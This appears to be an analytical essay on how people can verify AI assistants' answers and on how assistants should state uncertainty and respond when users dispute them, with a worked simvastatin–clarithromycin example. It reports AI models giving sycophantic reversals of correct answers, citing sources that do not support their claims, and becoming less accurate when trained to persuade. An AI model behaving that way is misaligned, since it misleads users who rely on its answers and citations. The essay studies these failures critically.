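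Even a poor adviser can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI classifies 10% correctly, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. By accepting the AI's correct answers and classifying the rest alone, the person gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

Some checks can confirm that a solution exists but can't rule one out. Following a proposed route can show that a maze has a way through, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them shows very little about the answer. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest route to each exit, but the user would still have to trust the AI's claim that no shorter routes exist.

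The user also needs enough knowledge to recognize a correct solution. Everyone knows that a route can't go through walls. The patient has no comparable knowledge of liver enzymes, but can recognize the name of a medicine in a list.

### A source that states the conclusion

A source can show that someone other than the assistant has reached the same conclusion, but the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. For example, a patient could find a genuine leaflet that supports the assistant's claim but is about a different statin from the one they take.

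*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 308 American participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response gave the answer alone or added an explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

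| What Theta provided | Accepted when Theta was right | Accepted when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects of links was statistically significant.

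Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7. If rejecting a correct answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the explanation helps overall when the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse, links alone may be better.

When links were available, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more links. Even in that group, most answers were wrong. Someone who opens a page about Brazil's population still has to find the continent's total and do the division. Links also raised people's confidence in their answers when Theta was wrong,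 from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

Readers can also look for contradictions within the answer, which requires no outside source and often little expertise. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Participants accepted the wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, versus 83.3% when it didn't), but most still missed or ignored the contradiction. An explanation can also be consistent and wrong.

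### How often does the source support the answer?

The links in that experiment were better than many that assistants provide. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of claims. Someone who only glanced at the page would miss many of the failures. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

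These models are no longer the newest, and the method may overstate the failures because the automatic judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported and the researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters for at least the relevance test. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the start of a source can inflate the rate of unsupported claims several times over.

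The choice of checker can also change the result. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one automatic checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also reached very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 11% of 98,020 claims lacked consistent support, mostly because no cited page mentioned them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) studied health questions and estimated that only 56.7% of cited statements had support on the page cited for them. The first audit compared each claim with every page the overview cited, a more lenient test than checking only the page linked beside the claim. In one example from the second audit, a parent asked whether to call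 a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate when graded against criteria written by physicians. A summary can match its sources and still leave out an important warning. Users therefore can't judge a whole answer by the quality of a few citations and should check the claim they intend to act on.

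Other measurements vary as widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put citation accuracy at 40% to 68% for three AI search engines, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which it ranged from 78% to 94%. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from four leading companies still had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a test that gave them the source document. It also cites a database of 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content.

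A non-expert can catch many unsupported claims by comparing their wording with the source's. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims and the quotations offered for them, distinguishes several ways a claim can go beyond its source. The claim may add a fact the source doesn't mention, turn "may consider" into "must", or apply advice for one group of patients to everyone. A reader can notice all of these without medical training, but only by reading the source passage.

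Few people click on the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. In a UK survey discussed in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The survey was for a publishers' association, whose members lose traffic when people don't click. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers.

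### Showing the passage

An assistant can make checking easier by showing the relevant passage along with the link. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested this with 162 people. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened species. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Canada.

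One group saw the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant. A third group saw an explanation and was told that a different AI had checked the answer. In fact, the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

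| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read the AI explanation missed far more errors. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The paragraphs saved time without reducing the number of errors people caught, but they made people reject more correct answers. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, the full text may be safer than a few paragraphs. The researchers excluded cases in which people hadn't opened the material, so the results apply only to people who check.

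More detail doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked unsupported claims. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations, but relied on the AI's text about as much when editing it. Some found the interface cluttered, and time was short. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that features that make checking easier, such as sources, have more reliable effects than general warnings.

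### A second opinion

A user who knows nothing about the subject can still get a second opinion. The other adviser has to be competent and reasonably unlikely to share the assistant's mistakes. For a question about combining medicines, it is probably best to ask a pharmacist "Can I take these together?" before revealing what the assistant said.

The second of the two 80%-accurate advisers described earlier catches 80% of the first one's errors if their mistakes are independent, but only 40% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

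Asking the same assistant again is an even weaker check. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. The AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment show another risk, which is that a user may mistake a second AI's response for an independent opinion when that AI was asked to defend the answer.

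### A calculation, a test or a prediction

Users can check some answers without relying on anyone else's word. Suppose an assistant calculates that a £10,000 loan at 0.5% interest a month, repaid over five years, costs £193.33 a month. Few borrowers know the formula for that figure, but they can check it with a spreadsheet that starts at £10,000 and, in each of 60 rows, adds 0.5% to the balance and subtracts £193.33. If the figure is right, the last balance should be within 20p of zero.

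This check shows that the sum is right for the numbers entered, but not that those numbers are right. If the user leaves out a fee the lender charges, the spreadsheet will still end near zero, but the loan will cost more than the user expects. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that gives the right answers on a few test rows may still fail on an unusual row that the user didn't try.

Some tests are too dangerous or too weak to be useful. Taking both tablets to see what happens has both faults. The combination is dangerous, but most patients would come to no harm, so feeling fine afterwards wouldn't show that it is safe.

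A user can also test an answer by checking a prediction based on it, if the result arrives before they have to commit to it. An assistant might say that a dishwasher has a blocked filter and will drain once the owner cleans it. The owner needs no expertise to see whether it drains. Draining is weaker evidence for the diagnosis if the dishwasher was likely to drain anyway.

Suppose the owner starts out 80% sure of the diagnosis, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the dishwasher would drain 95% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, seeing it drain raises the odds to

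4 × 0.95/0.30 ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. Now suppose an assistant predicts that a cold will improve within a week of taking a supplement. If 90% of colds would improve in that time anyway, the same calculation raises 80% only to about 81%. An assistant can make a prediction more useful by choosing a result that would be surprising if the answer were wrong, and by saying in advance what would count against it.

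### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof is the extreme case of an answer that is hard to find and easy to check. Someone writes every step of a mathematical proof in a precise language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The person running the program doesn't need to understand why the proof works.

In 2026, two companies reported computer-checked proofs written by AI agents. Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

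A non-mathematician can conclude that the formal version of each theorem follows from the axioms it uses without trusting the AI agents that wrote the proof, because the proof-checking program accepts only steps that follow the rules. It doesn't matter how the agents found a step or how convincingly they could explain it. But the user still has to trust three things.

A non-expert can sometimes check whether a theorem's formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone had accidentally required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless, because no such whole number exists. A patient reader with school mathematics could probably learn enough notation to check this statement. The classification of finite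 simple groups is much harder to check, because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a wrong definition of any of them could change its meaning. Most people would need to rely on mathematicians for that, but the mathematicians would only have to read the statement and definitions, not the whole proof.

The user also has to trust the axioms. A proof could pass the check by including the result, or something equivalent, as an extra axiom. Proof-checking programs such as Lean can list the axioms a theorem uses, so a specialist can quickly see whether they are the standard ones.

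Finally, the checking program must work correctly. A bug could make it accept a false step, and an AI that tries many proofs might trigger the bug by accident. Designers reduce this risk by keeping the core of the program small, and others can check the proof with a separately written program. A user who doesn't run the program also has to trust whoever reports the result.

These are much smaller things to trust than a 15,000-page argument, but few everyday questions can be settled this way. A formal proof could show that a program calculates a dose correctly from a given formula, but not that the formula is right for the patient, because that depends on facts about the body.

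### When is a check worth making?

Suppose a user would accept an answer if they didn't check it. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, d the chance that the check catches an error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the check then prevents the loss with probability d. Its average benefit is therefore (1 − p)dL, and it is worth making if

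cost of the check < (1 − p)dL.

If p = 0.95, d = 0.8 and L = 1,000, the check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units. For the baker, who would lose only 1 unit of flour, it is worth 0.04. It can therefore be sensible not to open a source, and the low click rates don't show how many people skip checks that would be worth making.

A second check is usually worth less. If the answer passes the first one, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to

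(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 1%,

so another independent check of the same quality is worth only about 8 units.

The formula also assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer. If it does so with probability f, and the user then loses the gain B from acting on that answer, the condition becomes

cost of the check < (1 − p)dL − pfB.

With B = 100 and f = 0.1, false alarms reduce the value of the check from 40 to 30.5. With the rates from Irons and colleagues and the same p, L and B, a check is worth about 28 units with the full article, 25 with the paragraphs and 18 with the AI explanation. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, the values for the full article and the paragraphs would be negative, because people would lose more by rejecting correct answers than they saved by catching wrong ones.

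False alarms do much less damage if the user responds to each alarm by asking someone better placed to judge. In the example with f = 0.1, the check raises an alarm for 13.5% of answers. If each alarm leads to a phone call that settles the question at a loss of 5 units, the average loss from calls is less than 1 unit per answer, and the original check is still worth about 39.

The calculation is different for someone who would otherwise reject the answer. The patient needs to be 99% sure that two medicines are safe together, and an assistant that is right 98% of the time says they are. The patient then checks the leaflet, a test that catches 80% of wrong reassurances and never disputes a correct one. If the leaflet shows no conflict, the patient's confidence would rise to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2), or about 99.6%, and the patient could reasonably skip the phone call.

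If the assistant correctly warns against the combination, checking can do more harm than good. A mistaken warning does the patient about 1 unit of harm, so even a check that caught 80% of mistaken warnings would prevent only 0.016 units of harm on average. But a patient who reads the Austrian study and wrongly dismisses a correct warning loses its benefit of 99 units. A patient who doubts a warning should keep following it until a pharmacist has answered.

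## What should the answer say, and what if the user doubts it?

An assistant has to fit its conclusion, its confidence, a reason and a way to check the answer into a reply the patient will read, and then respond sensibly if the patient disagrees. Two published sets of rules cover parts of this. OpenAI wrote one for its models, and researchers wrote the other for people who explain scientific evidence to the public.

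### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should generally voice uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should)" influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less sure, and when a wrong answer could do more harm.

By this test, an assistant that is 80% sure about the baker's dough can leave its doubt out, because the baker would go ahead anyway, but one that is 98% sure two medicines are safe together should mention its doubt, because the patient needs 99% certainty. The words "or should" cover a patient who would ignore the doubt but shouldn't. The test can be hard to apply, since the assistant often has to guess what the user stands to lose and whether they have anyone else to ask.

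OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Most people would probably accept this order, but an assistant can't act on it directly, because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. It also needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next.

Suppose no answer is worth 0 to the user, a confident right answer 10, a hedged right answer 8, a hedged wrong answer −10 and a confident wrong answer −30. (These values are invented.) If the answer is right with probability p, dropping the hedge gains 2 when the answer is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. The assistant should therefore drop the hedge when

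2p > 20(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 91%. A hedged answer is better than none when 8p > 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 56%. The assistant would answer plainly above 91%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

An assistant that chose its tone by consequences alone could sound certain about a danger it thought only 3% likely. Suppose a correct warning about two medicines is worth 99 units to the patient if it is confident and 80 if it is hedged, because some patients ignore hedged warnings. If the warning is mistaken, the patient loses 1 unit when it is confident and half a unit when it is hedged. If p is the probability that the warning is correct, confidence is better whenever 19p > 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 2.6%.

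That would be dishonest, and users would eventually learn to discount the assistant's warnings. The assistant can instead say how uncertain it is about the claim and still give firm advice: "I'm not sure whether these two medicines interact, but don't take them together until a pharmacist has checked."

Under the Model Spec, the model should also express doubt about its own answer in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", rather than in percentages, unless the user or developer asks for numbers. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI encourages round numbers and allows ranges. In one of its examples, the model may say that 100 to 150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did.

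OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the ranking or to the default against giving percentages.

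A larger revision followed on October 29, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. But OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, so the default preference for words over percentages, which is partly a matter of style, may have changed. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

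### Five rules for explaining evidence

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) argues that scientists too often borrow techniques designed to sell things. Its five rules apply to the two medicines roughly as follows.

- Inform, not persuade. The patient should come away better able to decide, even if they decide against the advice.
- Offer balance, but not false balance. The assistant can mention that most people who take both come to no harm, without presenting the combination as an open question.
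- Disclose uncertainties. If the assistant doesn't know when the patient can restart simvastatin, it should say so.
- State the quality of the evidence. An entry in an official leaflet deserves more weight than a single study of insurance records.
- Inoculate against misinformation. The assistant can warn in advance that feeling fine after taking both doesn't show that the combination is safe.

The two sets of rules agree on a good deal. Both require honesty about uncertainty, and both are wary of persuasion. (In the 2025 Model Spec, the model's intention when it points out a problem is "never to persuade the user".)

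They conflict most clearly over numbers. Blastland and colleagues advise using numbers, alone or with words, while OpenAI prefers words unless somebody asks for numbers. The research on climate reports favours Blastland, since readers tend to misjudge words like "likely". But Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, gives a reason to be cautious with numbers. People usually meet probabilities in weather forecasts, surgery odds and polls, so they assume that an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure. A client would be angry to learn that their financial adviser had guessed when quoting a 0.05% risk of ruin, even if the guess was sincere.

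OpenAI's default therefore makes sense for an untested model, which would also be guessing. Blastland's advice is better once the developer has measured the model's accuracy.

The rules also differ on how much doubt to disclose. Blastland and colleagues were advising people who speak to large audiences, some of whom will need caveats that others don't. An assistant talks to one person, who can ask a follow-up question, so it can more easily leave out doubts that would make no difference. However, OpenAI's ranking doesn't account for the quality of the evidence. A confident right answer ranks first whether it rests on ten trials or one, although the user may need to know which.

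### Three drafts for the patient

The patient has asked whether they can take simvastatin and clarithromycin together. An assistant that mainly wants to avoid blame might write:

> I'm not a doctor, and everyone's situation is different. Some antibiotics can interact with some cholesterol medicines, and this may sometimes be serious. Many people take several medicines without any problems, but it might be worth avoiding this combination. It's always best to consult a healthcare professional before changing your medication.

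A patient who reads this draft quickly could easily conclude that the combination is probably fine, even though nothing in the draft is false. The warning comes third, in the weakest sentence, after a general remark that has nothing to do with these two medicines. Someone who would hold off at even a 1% chance of danger should find the decision easy, but the draft makes it look difficult. Under OpenAI's ranking, the draft is a hedged right answer, and its hedges don't reflect any doubt the assistant has.

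Another assistant might just write:

> No, don't take them together.

This is much better for a patient who believes it. But it doesn't mention which medicine to leave out, and a patient who drops the antibiotic could be worse off than before. It also gives a doubtful patient nothing to check. If the assistant had wrongly concluded that the medicines were safe, it would have written "Yes, that's fine" in the same tone.

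A third draft takes five sentences:

> No, you shouldn't take simvastatin while you're taking clarithromycin, but you should keep taking the antibiotic. I'm very sure about this. You can check the simvastatin leaflet, which lists clarithromycin under "Do not take Simvastatin". My advice would be different if your antibiotic were azithromycin, or if you had already stopped simvastatin. A pharmacist can tell you when to restart simvastatin.

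The conclusion comes first because some people will read no further, and it includes the action because "no" alone is ambiguous. The assistant states its confidence in words because it has no test result to report. If the developer had measured its accuracy on drug interactions, the second sentence could be "In tests on questions like this, I was right 98 times out of 100." If the assistant were much less sure, the second sentence would be "I'm not certain that they interact", but the assistant would still advise leaving out the simvastatin until the patient had asked someone.

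The draft gives one reason, which the patient can confirm by reading one line, and doesn't mention liver enzymes. It also leaves out the Austrian study. A longer summary of the reasoning would include the study, but mentioning it here would weaken a correct warning to address an objection the patient hasn't raised. The assistant can bring it up if the patient asks for more.

The next sentence lists the assumptions the patient knows more about than the assistant does. OpenAI recommends stating an assumption when the user can easily correct it, and asking first when a wrong guess could do serious harm. If the patient had sent a blurry photo of the box, the assistant should have asked for the name of the antibiotic. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user sends an unreadable picture of a pill bottle, and the model should ask what the label says instead of guessing.

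People rarely open sources, so the last sentence gives the patient the exact place to look. An assistant that wrongly called the medicines safe would have to misstate the leaflet, and a patient who checked would notice. This doesn't protect patients who don't check, and it might leave them more confident than the first draft would.

### The same answer for other users

A pharmacist who asks the question can judge the mechanism, so the explanation that was useless to the patient becomes the most useful part:

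> Clarithromycin is contraindicated with simvastatin because it inhibits CYP3A4 and raises simvastatin exposure about tenfold, with a risk of rhabdomyolysis. The patient should stop simvastatin during the clarithromycin course and restart it when the course ends. Azithromycin is an alternative if it suits the infection.

The pharmacist can compare this with what they already know and work out what to do about another medicine that depends on the same enzyme. The assistant can't confirm that the user is a pharmacist, but that matters little here because anyone who can follow the instruction will do the right thing. It would matter more if professional wording made it hard for a layperson to tell what to do, or if the advice were safe only in a hospital.

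For the baker, "Yes, cover it and leave it in the fridge overnight" is enough. A confidence statement would not change what the baker does, and the answer doesn't need to suggest a check that would save only a few pence in flour on average.

Some users ask for only the answer. OpenAI classes the section on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which means that users can override it even implicitly, through context. Its rule against misleading people is stronger. Only explicit instructions can override it, and it covers leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding. So the assistant should shorten the answer until only the parts that affect the action remain:

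> No. Leave out the simvastatin, not the antibiotic, and ask a pharmacist when to restart.

An assistant that is unsure should say so even when the user wants a short answer, since this adds only a word or two, as in "Probably not."

### How often do models give way?

Suppose the patient reads the third draft and replies, "I took both last year and I was fine." Some patients would reply this way however the answer was worded. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of AI answers to medical questions whichever confidence or source indicator they saw.

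If the user doubts a correct answer, the assistant might abandon it. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should not change its position solely to agree with the user, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using mathematics problems and medical questions. After each answer, the researchers sent a rebuttal disputing it, whether it was right or wrong. Some rebuttals were simple denials, and others included arguments or citations. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%.

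The second figure understates how often the models abandoned correct answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was already wrong. At least 43.52% of the cases must have started with a wrong answer, since the models corrected that many. At most 56.48% therefore started with a right one, and the models gave up at least

14.66 / 56.48 ≈ 26%

of those. Rebuttals with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer. This is worrying for medical questions, because a user can easily find a real paper that seems to contradict good advice.

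The corrections are less reassuring than they look, because a model that reversed its answer whenever anybody objected would also correct every wrong answer that users disputed, while abandoning every right answer they disputed. Corrections show that a model is responding to evidence only if it changes its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones when the objections are equally good.

Sungwon Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came as a user's reply than when they saw both arguments side by side and had to choose between them. Models were also more likely to give way when the counterargument included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. An assistant might therefore do better to assess an objection as if a third person had made it before deciding how to answer the user.

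*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran et al., 2025) reports two opposite faults in models. They were too reluctant to give up their first answer when they could see it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it compared with advice that supported it. Training a model simply to be more stubborn would make the first fault worse.

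These were 2024 models or closely related ones, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These rates can't be compared with those from *SycEval* because they measure something broader, and many of the questions have no correct answer to abandon. They suggest, though, that sycophancy persists in some kinds of conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting a version of GPT-6 to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

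### New evidence and repetition

An assistant should take objections into account, because users may object more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose they dispute 10% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An objection then halves the odds that the answer is right. If the assistant was 98% sure, the odds fall from 49:1 to 24.5:1, and it should still be about 96% sure. If it was only 62% sure, its confidence should fall to about 45%, and it should look at the question again before replying.

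A user who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the assistant was right, so a second "you're wrong" adds almost no evidence that the answer is wrong. An assistant that keeps its answer through two objections and gives in on the third has changed it because the user was persistent.

The assistant needs to handle specific objections separately, such as these replies from the patient. In each case, the assistant starts 98% sure that the combination is dangerous.

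| The patient's reply | What it is worth | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No, you're wrong." | A weak sign of an error | Recheck if unsure, otherwise keep the answer |
| "I took both last year and I was fine." | Almost nothing | Explain why, and keep the answer |
| "My pharmacist said I could." | A great deal | Ask what the pharmacist knew |
| "Sorry, it's azithromycin." | It changes the question | Change the answer |

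The second reply is weak evidence because the harm is rare. If 99% of people on a dangerous combination would be fine, compared with 100% on a safe one, the reply multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99. The assistant should still be about 98% sure that the combination is dangerous.

The third reply is much stronger. Suppose a pharmacist would approve 95% of safe combinations and mistakenly approve 2% of dangerous ones. The pharmacist's approval then lowers the odds of danger from 49:1 to about 1:1. The assistant should admit that it is no longer sure, but a patient who should heed a warning with even a 1% chance of being right still has good reason to make one more phone call before taking the simvastatin, which the pharmacist may not have known about.

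When the assistant changes its answer, it should give the reason, for example "You said azithromycin, which changes my answer." The user can then tell whether the assistant has corrected itself or only given in to pressure. "You're right, my mistake" could mean either. If the assistant agrees with anyone who pushes hard enough, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

### What makes an assistant persuasive?

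An assistant that keeps its answer still has to decide how hard to argue for it. Language models can be persuasive, and a large study suggests that making them more persuasive tends to make them less accurate.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments, covering 707 political issues, in which 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how much people's views changed, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

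Additional training for persuasion made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods mattered more than tailoring arguments to each person or using larger models, which many people had worried about. They worked largely by getting the models to put more information into the conversation. Where they increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

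This doesn't prove that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that produces as many facts as it can may simply run out of accurate ones. The questions were also political, and users had no leaflet that could settle them. But the result is a warning against rewarding a model for persuading doubtful users. Such a model would probably learn to send the patient eight claims about statins when one hadn't persuaded them, and the patient couldn't tell which of the eight were wrong.

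An AI assistant can be both persuasive and accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and respond to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. However, the researchers had chosen a task on which the model was likely to be right, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary use.

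An assistant has even less reason to argue for its answer when a user disagrees. If it is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and users dispute 10% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, they dispute 95 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. An assistant that argued with every doubter would then be defending a wrong answer about 9.5% of the time, although only 5% of its answers are wrong overall.

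### Should it inform, argue or insist?

Some people think the assistant should only inform the user, others that it may argue its case with reasons the user can weigh, and others that it may insist when the stakes are high enough. Each policy needs testing both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. In the first case, the assistant correctly warns against taking the two medicines together, and the patient objects that they were fine last year. In the second, it wrongly says they are safe together, and the patient replies, "I thought there was a problem with that antibiotic."

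Informing the user without trying to persuade them is closest to both sets of published rules. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus, and adds that it isn't there to persuade them. If the assistant is wrong about the medicines, this approach works well, because the patient keeps their doubt and may call a pharmacist. If the assistant is right, the approach respects the patient's choice but leaves a plain mistake uncorrected. The flat-Earth example is an easy case because the user can safely keep their belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have answers too obvious to guide hard cases.

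The policy is also hard to follow strictly. Even mentioning the leaflet before the Austrian study influences the patient. OpenAI itself goes further than informing in other examples. In one, a user asks for help writing a resignation letter, and the model should pause before drafting it to remind them that they are saving for a house.

If the assistant is allowed to argue, it can explain why last year's experience doesn't show that the combination is safe. The patient can follow this without knowing any pharmacology, and may change their mind for a good reason. But an assistant that is wrong can argue too. It might reply that the patient is probably thinking of a different antibiotic, which is plausible and could easily talk them out of a correct doubt. Allowing arguments is safe only if the assistant sticks to reasons the patient can test, such as what the leaflet lists, and refers claims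 about liver enzymes to the pharmacist. Even then, readers may overestimate how well they can judge an argument that they find easy to follow.

Insisting is most useful when the assistant is right. A second, firmer warning might prevent a serious injury, and most people would expect a friend to give one. But when the assistant is wrong, insisting that the medicines are safe would be the worst of the three responses. High stakes are a reason for the assistant to encourage the patient's doubt.

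An assistant can insist on a step that is easy to reverse and does little harm if the assistant is wrong, which will often be the check itself. Insisting is reasonable in the simvastatin case because leaving the drug out until a pharmacist answers does very little harm if the warning is mistaken. A rule that assistants may insist on warnings but never on reassurances is nearly right, but some mistaken warnings are dangerous too. If an assistant wrongly tells someone to stop taking their epilepsy medicine, the stakes are just as high and the assistant feels just as justified in insisting, but the user could have a seizure. The assistant could instead insist that the user call a doctor before the next dose, without telling them to skip it.

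It therefore seems best for the assistant to argue by default with reasons the user can check, and to insist only when an easy precaution could prevent serious harm. This goes further than "I'm not here to persuade you", but it is compatible with the October 2026 rules that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, without treating its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. The assistant also has to be honest about the size of the risk, so it should not exaggerate the danger to the patient's muscles or omit that most people are unharmed, even if doing so would make the patient more likely to comply.

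To the patient who was fine last year, it might write:

> Most people who take both come to no harm, so being fine last year doesn't show that it's safe. I'd still leave out the simvastatin until you've spoken to a pharmacist, because taking both can occasionally cause serious harm, while skipping the simvastatin for now does you very little. If the pharmacist knows you take simvastatin and still says taking both is fine, I'd follow their advice over mine.

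If the patient replies "I'm taking them anyway", arguing a third time would probably achieve nothing, but the assistant shouldn't pretend to agree. It can say once more that it advises against this, and tell the patient to get medical help quickly if they notice unexplained muscle pain, weakness or dark urine.

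## How can a model be trained to do this?

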